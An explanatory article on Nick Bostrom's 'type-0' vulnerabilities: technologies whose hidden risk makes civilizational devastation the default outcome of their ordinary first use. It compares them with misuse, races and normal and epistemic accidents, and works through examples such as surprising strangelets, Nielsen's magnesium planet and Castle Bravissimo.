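# Type-0 vulnerabilities: technologies whose ordinary first use could devastate civilization

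## The urn of inventions and the vulnerable world hypothesis

A type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a danger so large and so well hidden that its ordinary first use would devastate civilization. Competent people could cause a global catastrophe by trying something new for good reasons and after the usual checks. As far as anyone knows, humanity has never come across such a technology, though scientists have more than once calculated whether a particular experiment might cause such a catastrophe.

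The term "Type-0" comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom asked whether some discoveries might be ruinous by default and sorted the possibilities into four types. Type-0 is the odd one out, but seeing why requires an understanding of the other three types and the hypothesis behind them.

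### The urn

Bostrom pictures human creativity as a giant urn full of balls. Each ball stands for a possible idea, discovery or invention, and people do research by reaching in and pulling balls out. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Others have come in shades of gray, either moderately harmful or a mixed blessing, and he puts nuclear weapons among these. He judges the total effect on human life to have been overwhelmingly good: the world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries. (He is less sure about animals, because of factory farming.)

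A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. European advances in seafaring and warfare ruined many indigenous societies in the Americas and Australia. Bostrom allows that one could call this a black-ball event for them, but it falls outside the definition because the inventions came from elsewhere. He knows of no civilization destroyed by its own inventions, though a few local cultures may come close. He cites Jared Diamond's much-disputed account, in which the people of Easter Island cut down their own forests and then suffered environmental collapse.

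Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball through luck. In the simple form of his model, nobody can tell a ball's color before drawing it, so care and wisdom could hardly explain why no black ball has come up. He later modifies the urn to allow for clues.

Inventions also cannot be put back in the urn. As Bostrom puts it, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the extraction of useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines a different history in which the idea made bombs easy for anyone to build and Szilard saw this at once. Keeping quiet would not have helped for long, because others would have had the same idea. Warning his colleagues would have spread it, because he would have had to explain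 the danger. If a government had banned nuclear physics, some of the excluded physicists would have guessed why, and scientists abroad would have continued their work. Even the collapse of civilization might not have erased the discovery, because survivors could pass it down, and if they forgot it, their descendants would find it again when they returned to physics.

On this account, an invention is permanent because it remains physically possible. Secrecy and bans can change who knows about it and when. If a technology does its damage the first time anyone uses it, putting the ball back in the urn would be too late anyway.

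Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, to include scientific ideas, organizational techniques, institutional designs and ideologies as well as machines. Any of these could in principle be a black ball.

### Earlier fears

The worry is at least as old as the atomic bomb. In *The Atomic Bomb*, a newspaper article he was writing when he learned of the attack on Nagasaki, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1945) wrote that "either we shall all perish" or mankind would have to acquire a little common sense. He also repeated a story that those working on the bomb had feared it might destroy "not only the enemy, but the whole planet", a danger much closer to a type-0 vulnerability.

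That November he raised the question more generally in the House of Lords. According to Hansard (1945), the official record of the British Parliament, he asked whether a scientific society can continue to exist or must inevitably destroy itself. He answered that nations had to abolish war and make a strong international body the sole holder of atomic weapons. Otherwise, civilization would be reduced to a few people in outlying districts who were too unscientific to build bombs.

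Ten years later the mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, traced the danger to the world in which technology develops, which he called "undersized and underorganized". He argued that from the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, the industrial revolution had new territory to spread into and larger political units to contain it. This room to expand had acted as a safety factor, but it was running out because the earth is finite. He anticipated much of Bostrom's thinking about world order, but not type-0 vulnerabilities, because he ruled out accidental events and human errors as the source of the crisis.

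*Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reference page on the effective altruism community's EA Forum, notes that these earlier writers did not define the idea precisely or analyze it rigorously. It still describes Russell's speech as arguably an early expression of the hypothesis, though he spoke only of nuclear war. In 1945, no other known technology gave reason for such a fear.

### The hypothesis

Put loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's stricter version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

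The forecast applies only if the world keeps inventing and stays organized roughly as it is now, so civilization could survive even if the hypothesis is true. Bostrom also says that vulnerabilities can begin and end. If someone found an easy way to set off nuclear explosions, a period of vulnerability would begin. It would end once people could afford to stop such explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or once they lost the ability to produce them. If neither happened, the world would remain vulnerable permanently, and its safety would depend on changing the default condition in whatever way that danger required.

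The semi-anarchic default condition is a description of the present world order, and Bostrom gives it three features.

- **Limited capacity for preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Every state tries to prevent murder, and murders go on.
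- **Limited capacity for global governance.** The world has no reliable way of solving coordination problems between states or of protecting what they share, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motivations.** There are a great many actors, both people and states, with a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Many act largely for money, power, status, comfort or convenience. A few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves, and Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

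Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom treats anarchy as a matter of degree, hence "semi", and extends the idea to individuals, whom even a well-run state controls only imperfectly. This imperfect control matters little while a single person can do only limited harm, but it would matter a great deal if one person could destroy a city.

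Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. With more than eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is over 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of world population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. He compares the economic threshold with the Great Depression, which cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less and from which the world had mostly recovered within a few years.

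Bostrom sets the threshold below human extinction, though he mentions a version of the hypothesis that uses extinction instead. The lower threshold suits his purpose, which is to ask when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies such as intensive surveillance or a world government. He supposes that people who distrust surveillance would still accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. The exact figures are a stipulation, but they affect what counts as a type-0 vulnerability. The famous scenarios tend to end with no survivors, yet an accident that left five in six people alive would also qualify.

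Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he says the available evidence makes it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. *How vulnerable is the world?*, a 2021 restatement for general readers by Bostrom and van der Merwe, takes the same position. The position is modest, since a person can hold it without believing that any black balls exist. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, finds the true-or-false framing unhelpful. He would rather ask how vulnerable the world is, on a spectrum, and he thinks its place on that spectrum changes with technology and institutions. The strict wording of the hypothesis partly supports him, because "extremely likely" and "sufficiently" are already matters of degree.

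### The types of vulnerability

A type-1 vulnerability exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes civilizational devastation extremely likely. Bostrom's example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. One person could probably not bring down civilization this way, since they would have to build hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. But hundreds of people acting alone could each destroy a city. He thinks it plausible that, in a population of billions, hundreds would do so out of hatred, revenge, greed or delusion, or just to see what would happen.

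The harder it is to cause destruction with a technology, the more destructive the technology must be to count as a civilizational vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape destruction, and Bostrom doubts that this would amount to a civilizational vulnerability. If the same effort produced a biological agent that could kill billions from a single release, it certainly would.

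In a type-2a vulnerability, technology has reached a level at which powerful actors can devastate civilization and, in the default condition, have incentives to do so or to take actions that risk the same result. The example is "safe first strike". Bostrom and van der Merwe note that the United States and the Soviet Union together held more than 60,000 nuclear warheads by 1986. Many political scientists think that second-strike capability, which each country had acquired by the mid-1960s, helped restrain them. This meant having weapons, especially on submarines, that could survive an attack and hit back.

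Bostrom imagines a world without that restraint, in which submarines were easy to track, warheads were so fragile that one explosion would wreck others over a wide area, and missile launches were very hard to detect. The side that struck first would then have come through fairly well, or might have believed that it would. Either government could have started a war it did not want because it feared that the other, also out of fear, was about to attack.

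In a type-2b vulnerability, a very large number of people without such power have incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect devastates civilization. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so that emissions would bring a rise of 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of the roughly 3 degrees actually expected. Fossil fuels are also cheaper and more plentiful in this scenario, and clean energy is harder to develop. No single driver or user of electricity could do noticeable harm, and each would have an everyday reason to continue.

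The motives differ across these cases. Easy nukes are dangerous because a rare kind of person can get hold of a widely available tool. In the first-strike and warming examples, ordinary people and governments do the damage because their situation rewards it. In each case, the harm comes from recognizable motives, and better policing or coordination might in principle stop it.

A new technology might also cause disaster by accident, especially where it creates conditions that have never existed on Earth before, so Bostrom added another category. A type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk that makes inadvertent civilizational devastation the default outcome of its discovery.

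## What makes a vulnerability type-0

That definition sets five conditions: there is a technology, its risk is hidden, harm is the default outcome, the harm follows from the discovery, and the harm amounts to civilizational devastation. Bostrom also uses "inadvertent" in a special sense, to mean that the disaster comes from bad luck and not from a failure of coordination. "Hidden" and "discovered" can each be read in more than one way, and different readings can give opposite answers about whether the same invention qualifies.

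### Some technology

This condition excludes natural disasters. Bostrom accepts that there could be natural vulnerabilities, such as a barrage of meteors on course for Earth, but those would arise regardless of what people had invented. He thinks technology is plausibly the greater danger, though he finds this less clear for devastation than for existential catastrophe.

Whether a technology is dangerous also depends on where people use it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain sealed in a thin coat of inert oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants have never seen a fire. But if someone produced a little oxygen and an intense spark, the grains would ignite through their coating. Burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide, which would release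 more oxygen, and the fire would spread across the sands and consume everything. A chemist who lit a single fire outdoors there, for good reasons, might burn the world, even though fire is one of the oldest and most useful technologies on Earth.

Nielsen writes that he used to think the laws of physics and a civilization's level of technology determined whether such "recipes for ruin" exist. He now thinks accidents of history also matter. For example, whether a new molecule starts a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it. The same invention could therefore be a type-0 vulnerability in one century and harmless in another.

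### Hidden risk

A risk is "hidden" in Bostrom's sense if the usual checks would miss it, even if someone could have found it. In a footnote, he describes type-0 as the limiting case of type-1, in which devastation requires no ill-intentioned people. It requires only normally responsible people who are willing to go ahead after giving the technology "an ordinary amount of scrutiny".

What counts as usual varies between societies. Suppose two civilizations live on planets like Nielsen's. Chemists in the first customarily test any new gas on a tray of local sand in a sealed chamber before taking it outside, while chemists in the second have no such custom. When the first civilization discovers fire, it will probably lose only a tray of sand, but the second will probably lose everything. So only the second has a type-0 vulnerability, even though the chemistry is the same on both planets.

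The vulnerability therefore depends partly on nature and partly on the habits of the people exploring it. This fits badly with the simple urn, in which a ball has its color before anyone draws it. Bostrom seems to accept the point anyway, since he remarks in another footnote that leaders with strong powers of surveillance might be more or less prone to foolish decisions that increase type-0 vulnerabilities.

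Habits matter only up to a point. A researcher who skips checks that her colleagues would insist on is careless, and the risk she runs is not hidden in Bostrom's sense. If no practical check could reveal a danger, it makes no difference how conscientious a society is.

Scrutiny also depends on how much danger people will accept after looking for it. That standard seems to have changed within a generation. Around 2000, physicists assessed whether collider experiments could set off a reaction that would destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, an early paper by the physicist Adrian Kent, notes that one group of assessors at first called a risk of about 1 in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error".

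Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, recalls that colleagues resisted even the elementary point that the size of a loss matters as well as its probability. An upper limit of 2 in 100,000 on the chance of accidentally destroying the Earth still allows an expected loss of about 100,000 lives. He thinks the safety arguments of that time would meet much stronger resistance today, and he credits research centers that study existential risk. This is the impression of one participant, who thinks his own side has gained support. If he is right, some experiments that would have passed review in 2000 would not pass now, and a flaw in an experiment's safety case would be less likely to end in disaster.

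### Risks that a few people know about

A risk can still count as hidden when specialists have considered it. In Bostrom's preferred example, "surprising strangelets," a high-energy physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter, and destroys the planet. Physicists had already analyzed this possibility in print and found the chance negligible. In the scenario, everyone concerned has heard of the danger, but they do not know that the reassuring analysis is wrong.

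The case is harder when a specialist knows how large the danger is. Under Bostrom's footnote, the risk should count as hidden if that knowledge would not normally inform the people who decide to go ahead. It is not hidden if reviewers would ordinarily consult the specialist, but it is if they would have no reason to ask or would reasonably take the warning for another false alarm.

Knowledge can easily fail to spread from one field to another. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, the American military's chief of staff at the end of the Second World War, who insisted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy in Annapolis, but the bomb depended on newer physics, and the idea was plausible only to people who understood that physics.

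Specialists may also prefer to keep quiet. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) is a survey of experts about vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. Some invitees said they had not responded because the media might misuse the results to suggest that current experiments are dangerous. The researchers speculate that some who did respond may have lowered their estimates for the same reason, probably without realizing it. This suggests that ordinary scrutiny works less well on subjects that scientists find embarrassing, though it isn't evidence that anyone is concealing a real danger. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) describes more generally how serious academics may avoid a topic because it attracts cranks, leaving important questions unstudied.

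Hidden risks can be discovered before a technology is used. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in a "tech tree" that could show in advance where the dangerous ones lie. To the extent that such a map is feasible, a civilization that never attempts one has more type-0 vulnerabilities than it needs to.

### When it is discovered

Taken literally, Bostrom's definition places the disaster at the technology's discovery. A few paragraphs later, however, he describes it as a result of use, when the key actors "decide to proceed with using the technology" because they wrongly believe the benefits outweigh the costs.

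Discovery and use can be many years apart. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and the first nuclear explosive went off in 1945. If that explosion had set fire to the atmosphere, physicists would have had twelve years after the discovery to notice the problem. Bostrom evidently means use, because he dates the end of the human story to 1945 when he imagines this catastrophe.

"Use" can refer to several different moments. In the strangelet scenario, the harm begins with the first experiment, because the laboratory apparatus is itself the dangerous technology. In other cases, it might begin with the first deployment. A self-copying organism, for example, could be harmless in a sealed laboratory but unstoppable after a day outdoors. Or the harm might begin only with use at scale, if a substance with no noticeable effect in kilogram amounts becomes dangerous once millions of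 tons have built up. Conceivably, merely knowing an idea could be enough to cause harm, without any use.

The main practical difference is how much warning people get. Before a dangerous first experiment, they have only theory, calculation and any comparable natural events. Before a first deployment, they can run laboratory trials, though these may omit conditions that matter outdoors. With use at scale, they may have decades of observations, as they did with real products that caused harm slowly.

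A long delay makes it harder for a danger to stay hidden. If the harm from a substance becomes visible while it is still reversible, but millions of people keep using it because each of them profits, the problem is now one of incentives and the world has a type-2b vulnerability. But if the damage is beyond repair by the time ordinary monitoring could detect it, the users were in much the same position as the physicists in the strangelet scenario. Bostrom's later description covers this case well, but his formal wording covers it only if "when it is discovered" can include devastation thirty or forty years after the discovery.

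### Whether knowledge alone could do it

Bostrom counts scientific ideas, ideologies and institutional designs as technologies, but most ideas have no effect until people act on them. If every government adopted a promising new monetary system and it wrecked the world economy, the harm would come from adopting the system, which economists could have discussed safely for years. Knowledge alone would be a type-0 vulnerability only if people's knowing something led to disaster without anyone putting it to use.

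Exposure to information has caused harm on a small scale. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom mentions studies linking news reports of suicides to imitations, and a 1997 Japanese cartoon with a flashing explosion that sent 685 children to hospital by ambulance. Some 5 to 10 per cent of viewers had mild symptoms, a few of them possibly from mass hysteria, and there were no reports of lasting damage. The cartoon harmed viewers more through the flashing they saw than through anything they learned. None of Bostrom's examples comes close to the threshold of devastation. To reach it by killing, a piece of information would have to be deadly to more than a billion people and spread to them before anyone noticed the harm.

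The most serious attempt at such a case concerns the possibility that we live in a computer simulation. If civilizations like ours will one day run many simulations of their own ancestors, the argument goes, then we are probably in one already. In 2012 a group of physicists at the University of Washington described experiments that might test whether we are. The philosopher Preston Greene argues in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that such tests could get the simulation shut down, though he calls his conclusions provisional. Researchers would run ancestor simulations largely to learn how history might have gone under different conditions, and a population that changed its behavior because it found out it was simulated would no longer be much use for that purpose. Greene adds that programmers today usually stop and restart a program that malfunctions, because repairing it while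 it runs is harder.

In this scenario the apparatus is harmless and the result causes the damage. This is the closest anyone has come to describing a discovery that is fatal in itself, but it still depends on someone outside the world reacting to what people inside it have learned. The world would also have to be a research simulation, run by people who would rather stop it than adjust it or let it continue.

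*Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, objects that every civilization, including the real one, probably goes through a stage of wondering whether it is simulated. An accurate simulation would include this stage, so its makers would have little reason to panic when it arrived. This is a good answer to the fear that philosophy might end the world, but a weaker answer to the fear that a successful experiment might. An unsimulated civilization could run the same experiment but would never get a true positive, so a simulated population that got one would have departed from the original history.

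Type-0 vulnerabilities overlap with information hazards but differ from them. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is an example. A type-0 catastrophe does not require information to spread, since one laboratory could cause it without telling anyone. The information also does not have to be true. A mistaken ideology could qualify as a technology in Bostrom's broad sense, but his paper on information hazards leaves false information aside. The two concepts overlap most in what Bostrom calls "development hazard", which includes the risk that progress in some field will produce a technology likely to cause a severe accident.

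Limiting who knows the virus sequence may make people safer, whereas a type-0 vulnerability is dangerous because the people in charge lack a crucial fact. The obvious remedy is to tell them, but the warning can itself be an information hazard. Once the chemists on Nielsen's planet understand what a spark would do, responsible people will stop making sparks, but anyone who wants to destroy the world will know how, and the type-0 vulnerability will have become a type-1. Nielsen compares such knowledge to the demons of folklore, which a person could summon by saying their true names.

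### Default outcome

The default outcome is what happens if people carry on as normal. In the abstract of his paper, Bostrom describes a vulnerable world as one in which devastation "almost certainly" comes by default. By that standard, a technology is type-0 only if someone who knew all the facts would expect its ordinary use to cause devastation.

Bostrom's discussion of strangelets is less precise. He gives two ways an experiment might destroy the Earth after experts had judged the chance negligible. The improbable outcome could occur through sheer bad luck, or the analysis could contain a hidden flaw, which he considers far more likely in this case. Both would be bad luck in the everyday sense, though the second involves an error rather than just an improbable outcome.

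A hypothetical machine works by a truly random process, such as radioactive decay, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world each time someone runs it. A second hypothetical machine is deterministic, so it would destroy the world either every time or never. Its builders, relying on the best available theory, are 99.9 per cent confident that it is harmless. Before the first run, a careful engineer would put the risk at 1 in 1,000 for either machine.

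After the first run, the two machines behave differently. The random machine carries the same 0.1 per cent risk every time, so the chance of disaster at some point in *n* runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 63 per cent after 1,000 runs and 95 per cent after 3,000. If the world survives the other machine's first run, that machine is harmless and every later run under the same conditions is safe. If a thousand identical Earths each ran one of these machines once, the random machine would destroy about one of them, while the other would destroy either all thousand or none.

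Civilization survives a single run of the random machine by default. If a run does cause a catastrophe, it therefore does not fit the strict wording of the definition, though it would if ordinary use meant thousands of runs. The other machine fits exactly if it is the deadly kind, because devastation is certain from the moment someone decides to switch it on, and people wrongly think it unlikely.

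So "bad luck" has two meanings here. With the random machine, the builders could have made the same decision about the same machine and survived. The builders of the deadly machine had no chance of surviving, and were unlucky because their reasonable judgment turned out to be wrong, whether because of the laws of nature or a mistake in their theory. More study might have corrected the mistake in time. Studying the random machine could only have given its builders a more accurate estimate of the risk, and they would still have had to decide whether to take it.

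Real cases can involve both chance and miscalculation. An outcome might be random, but people might put the probability of catastrophe at one in a million when it is really one in two. Bostrom does not separate chance from miscalculation, and at one point he writes "miscalculation/bad luck" as though they were the same. His definition makes most sense if the bad luck that matters is misjudging the risk.

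### Devastation

Bostrom's thresholds are global, so an experiment that wiped out a country of 300 million people would fall well short, because it would kill under 4 per cent of the world's population rather than the required 15. But an experiment could qualify without killing anyone directly if it somehow ruined the world's electrical equipment and kept global output below half its former level for eleven years.

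### The clauses applied

Suppose a company invents a catalyst for cleaning polluted seawater, and the catalyst passes every usual test. In its first trial at sea, it sets off a reaction that no ordinary check would have revealed. The reaction spreads through the oceans, and two billion people die in the resulting famine. This example satisfies all five conditions. Each case below changes one fact in it.

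| What changes | Condition in question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A mineral from an undersea volcano starts the reaction, and no company is involved. | Some technology | Not type-0. This is a natural disaster. |
| A routine tank test shows the reaction spreading, and the company goes ahead anyway. | Hidden risk | Not type-0. Ordinary scrutiny found the danger. |
| The trial has one chance in a million of starting the reaction. The company plans only one trial, and the chance comes up. | Default outcome | Not type-0 on the strict wording, because the expected outcome was survival. |
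| The trial does no harm. The reaction starts after thirty years of worldwide use, with no earlier sign of trouble. | When it is discovered | Not type-0 if the harm must come at discovery, but type-0 if ordinary use is enough. |
| The reaction stays within one enclosed sea and ruins the fisheries of six countries. | Devastation | Not type-0. The harm is far below the threshold. |

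## How type-0 differs from accidents, misuse and races

In the catalyst example, nobody at the company wanted to hurt anyone, the catalyst cleaned seawater as its makers intended, and no competitor was forcing them to hurry. Two billion people could also die if any of those facts were different. A terrorist might release the catalyst on purpose, a storage tank might leak, or the company might rush its sea trial because a rival was about to hold one. The differences matter because a measure that prevents one of these disasters may do nothing about another. Better locks might keep the terrorist out, for instance, but they wouldn't stop the company's own chemists, who have access to the catalyst.

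### Misuse

Bostrom calls type-0 the limiting case of type-1, in that the number of ill-intentioned people needed to cause a catastrophe falls to zero. In the type-1 scenario "easy nukes", a catastrophe takes hundreds of such people, each destroying a city. With a biological agent that could kill billions from a single release, one team of five is enough.

As the number of people needed to cause devastation falls, reducing the supply of people with destructive motives becomes less useful. Bostrom suggests that halving this group, which he calls the apocalyptic residual, would cut the risk from type-1 vulnerabilities by only about 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many such people a future technology would require, and he treats each order of magnitude, over a range of several, as about equally likely. Halving the group shrinks it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the threshold could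 lie anywhere within a span of three to six orders of magnitude, the chance that it falls between the group's old and new sizes is roughly 5 to 10 per cent.

Ćirković still wants to shrink the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to destroy civilization, mainly by resisting totalitarianism, which he thinks radicalizes many of them. This would do nothing against a type-0 vulnerability, because the catastrophe can happen without any of these people.

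A type-0 vulnerability requires no ill-intentioned people, so the danger normally has to be hidden, because responsible people do not knowingly destroy the world unless they are under great pressure. A type-1 vulnerability requires no hidden risk. Everyone could know exactly what the glass, metal and battery would do, and that knowledge would make matters worse. On Nielsen's magnesium planet, revealing the danger of sparks would stop responsible people from making them, and it would then take one ill-intentioned person to cause the disaster.

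Bostrom's definitions of types 1, 2a and 2b all refer to the semi-anarchic default condition, but his definition of type-0 does not. The omission makes sense because leaving that condition might not be enough to prevent a type-0 catastrophe. Excellent policing might catch a person assembling a bomb, but an officer watching a physicist switch on a collider would see someone doing a lawful job properly, and a world government might even have paid for the machine.

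### Accidents

Reactor meltdowns and the escape of viruses from laboratories are also unintended, but they happen when events depart from the plan. The staff meant to keep the core cool or the virus inside, and they knew roughly what could happen if they failed. In a type-0 catastrophe, people may carry out the plan perfectly. If a collider destroyed the Earth by producing strange matter, the machine might have worked exactly as the physicists wanted, and the error would lie in what everyone believed about such collisions.

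Some operating accidents, like type-0 disasters, happen without anyone doing anything seriously wrong, so fault does not distinguish the two. The sociologist Charles Perrow called these "normal accidents". His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* traces the idea to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Three of the four things that failed there had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone, but the four interacted in a way that nobody had foreseen. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, the operators made things worse by following their training, and over half the core melted.

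Perrow thinks such accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect each other in ways the designers cannot fully anticipate. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly leads to another and leaves little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow calls an accident "normal" if it is an inescapable part of the system, even if it is rare. He does not count the disasters at Chernobyl or at the Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, as normal accidents, because he thinks designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in both.

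A type-0 technology needs neither property, since a single spark would be enough on Nielsen's planet. Perrow also argues that even a serious accident seldom becomes a catastrophe, because so many other things have to go wrong at the same time. Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The United States government later calculated that American plants had had 17 releases with the same potential in 20 years, but without the other conditions that made Bhopal so deadly. For a chemical leak, these can include the wind direction and a crowded neighborhood that gets no warning. With a type-0 technology, devastation is the default outcome, and avoiding it would take luck. The death toll also has to be more than 100,000 times that of Bhopal, unless the damage is economic, so the harm would probably have to spread by itself or come from very widespread use.

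Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, describes a kind of accident that is closer to type-0, the "epistemic accident". It happens because a technical belief turns out to be false, even though people had good reasons to hold it. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii in 1988. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant died.

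Boeing's engineers had divided the plane's metal skin into ten-inch panels, with straps between them to stop a tear from spreading, and had allowed for ruptures of up to 40 inches. They believed that fatigue cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time. They tested half a section of fuselage by pressurizing it 150,000 times, twice its intended lifetime, and found no major cracks. But the test section was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha plane was 19 years old, and salt water had seeped between badly bonded sheets of its skin. A row of tiny cracks along the rivets suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop.

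The example is open to dispute because federal investigators also criticized the airline's maintenance program, though the airline protested that the plane had met every official requirement. If the investigators were right, the accident was easier to avoid than Downer suggests, but the engineers' belief about cracks was false either way.

Downer argues that a particular normal accident is unlikely to happen twice because it takes a rare combination of small failures, whereas an epistemic accident will probably recur until someone corrects the false belief. In 1954, for example, two de Havilland Comet airliners crashed within four months from the same cause, metal fatigue that started at the corners of their square windows. Normal accidents resemble the random machine in the previous section, and epistemic accidents resemble the deadly deterministic one. Downer also expects more epistemic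 accidents in highly innovative technology, where engineers have less experience to rely on, much as Bostrom worries most about technologies that create unprecedented conditions.

A type-0 catastrophe is much like an epistemic accident on a global scale, but society could not rely on repeated failures to make the technology safer. Downer credits much of the safety of modern aircraft to what engineers learned from decades of crashes. Nobody could learn from an experiment that killed everyone, and if one in six people died, the survivors might find out what had gone wrong, but only after more than a billion deaths.

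In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that even the most rigorous safety assessments can contain undetectable errors. If so, no amount of checking could guarantee that a new technology is not type-0. But unusually thorough checking might still find a danger that ordinary checking would miss.

An operating accident could also reveal a type-0 vulnerability. Suppose engineers design a new kind of reactor so complex and tightly coupled that one is bound to melt down within a few decades. Everyone expects a meltdown to be a local disaster, but the molten core would start a reaction that devastates the world. The meltdown would be a normal accident, but the reactor would still be a type-0 technology, at least if the default outcome includes what happens over decades of ordinary use. A technology can be type-0 even when the devastation starts with a broken part, because people may have foreseen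 the breakage without foreseeing its consequences.

### Castle Bravissimo

Bostrom admits that "Castle Bravissimo", one of his illustrations of a type-0 vulnerability, does not fit perfectly. He named it after Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 that was more than twice as powerful as its designers had calculated. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, scientists had correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom imagines a world in which it could, and in which this was as easy to overlook as the error behind Castle Bravo. The test would then have ended all life on Earth.

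That looks like a type-0 vulnerability, but Bostrom then changes what the scientists know. In the new version, careful calculations show a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the air and the oceans, and another ten years of study would settle whether it would. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb, would presumably have thought it highly desirable for humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany had an advanced bomb project, and that Hitler might not stop for a 1 per cent risk of destroying the world. They might have tested their bomb anyway, to make it less likely that the Nazis would end up as the only nuclear power.

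Rivalry can distort this decision, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the Americans believe there is a 60 per cent chance that Germany will test a bomb whatever they do. If they hold back, the chance that the atmosphere burns falls only from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent, because a German test would be just as dangerous. Going ahead therefore adds 0.4 of a percentage point of risk, which might seem worth accepting to keep Hitler from a nuclear monopoly. German leaders could reason in the same way. But if the two governments could rely on each other to wait, the risk during those ten years would be zero, and by the end both would know whether a test was safe.

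In this version, nobody wants to destroy anything, so people would ordinarily call the result an accident. But powerful actors also have incentives to risk devastating civilization, as in a type-2a vulnerability. The only difference from a usual type-2a case is that the harm is uncertain. The American and German governments would have created a risk externality, meaning that their choices would have endangered everyone else on Earth, who had no part in the decision.

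In everyday English, "inadvertent" would cover this catastrophe too, which is why Bostrom narrows the word to exclude failures of coordination.

Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Americans tested their bomb. Bostrom points out that many of the scientists had justified their work by the danger of a German bomb but continued after Germany's defeat. Fear of Hitler could explain why they built the bomb, but not why they would have taken a 1 per cent risk that July. Hitler may also have been more wary than his enemies assumed. According to his armaments minister, Albert Speer, the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway chain reaction with Hitler, and Bostrom says this may have further reduced Hitler's enthusiasm for the bomb.

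### The test of coordinated actors

Bostrom distinguishes bad luck from a failure of coordination by asking what the key actors would do if they were adequately coordinated. With a type-0 vulnerability, they would still use the technology, wrongly believing that its benefits outweighed its harms.

Coordinated governments would probably have waited out the ten years in the 1 per cent version of "Castle Bravissimo". That suggests the case is type-2a, but Bostrom doesn't settle the classification, because it is unclear how much of the disaster would have come from poor coordination and how much from miscalculation.

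This is why he prefers "surprising strangelets" as an example. Even if all the world's governments and physicists were perfectly coordinated, they would have no safety reason to cancel the experiment if they accepted the mistaken analysis that the collider was safe. They could decide to run it without fearing a rival.

Bostrom concedes in a footnote that coordination problems may affect even this case. The people who allocate science funding may care more than taxpayers do about satisfying intellectual curiosity, and less about keeping risks low or producing practical benefits. Countries also compete for prestige, which may raise spending on basic science, particularly high-energy physics. A better coordinated world might therefore build fewer colliders.

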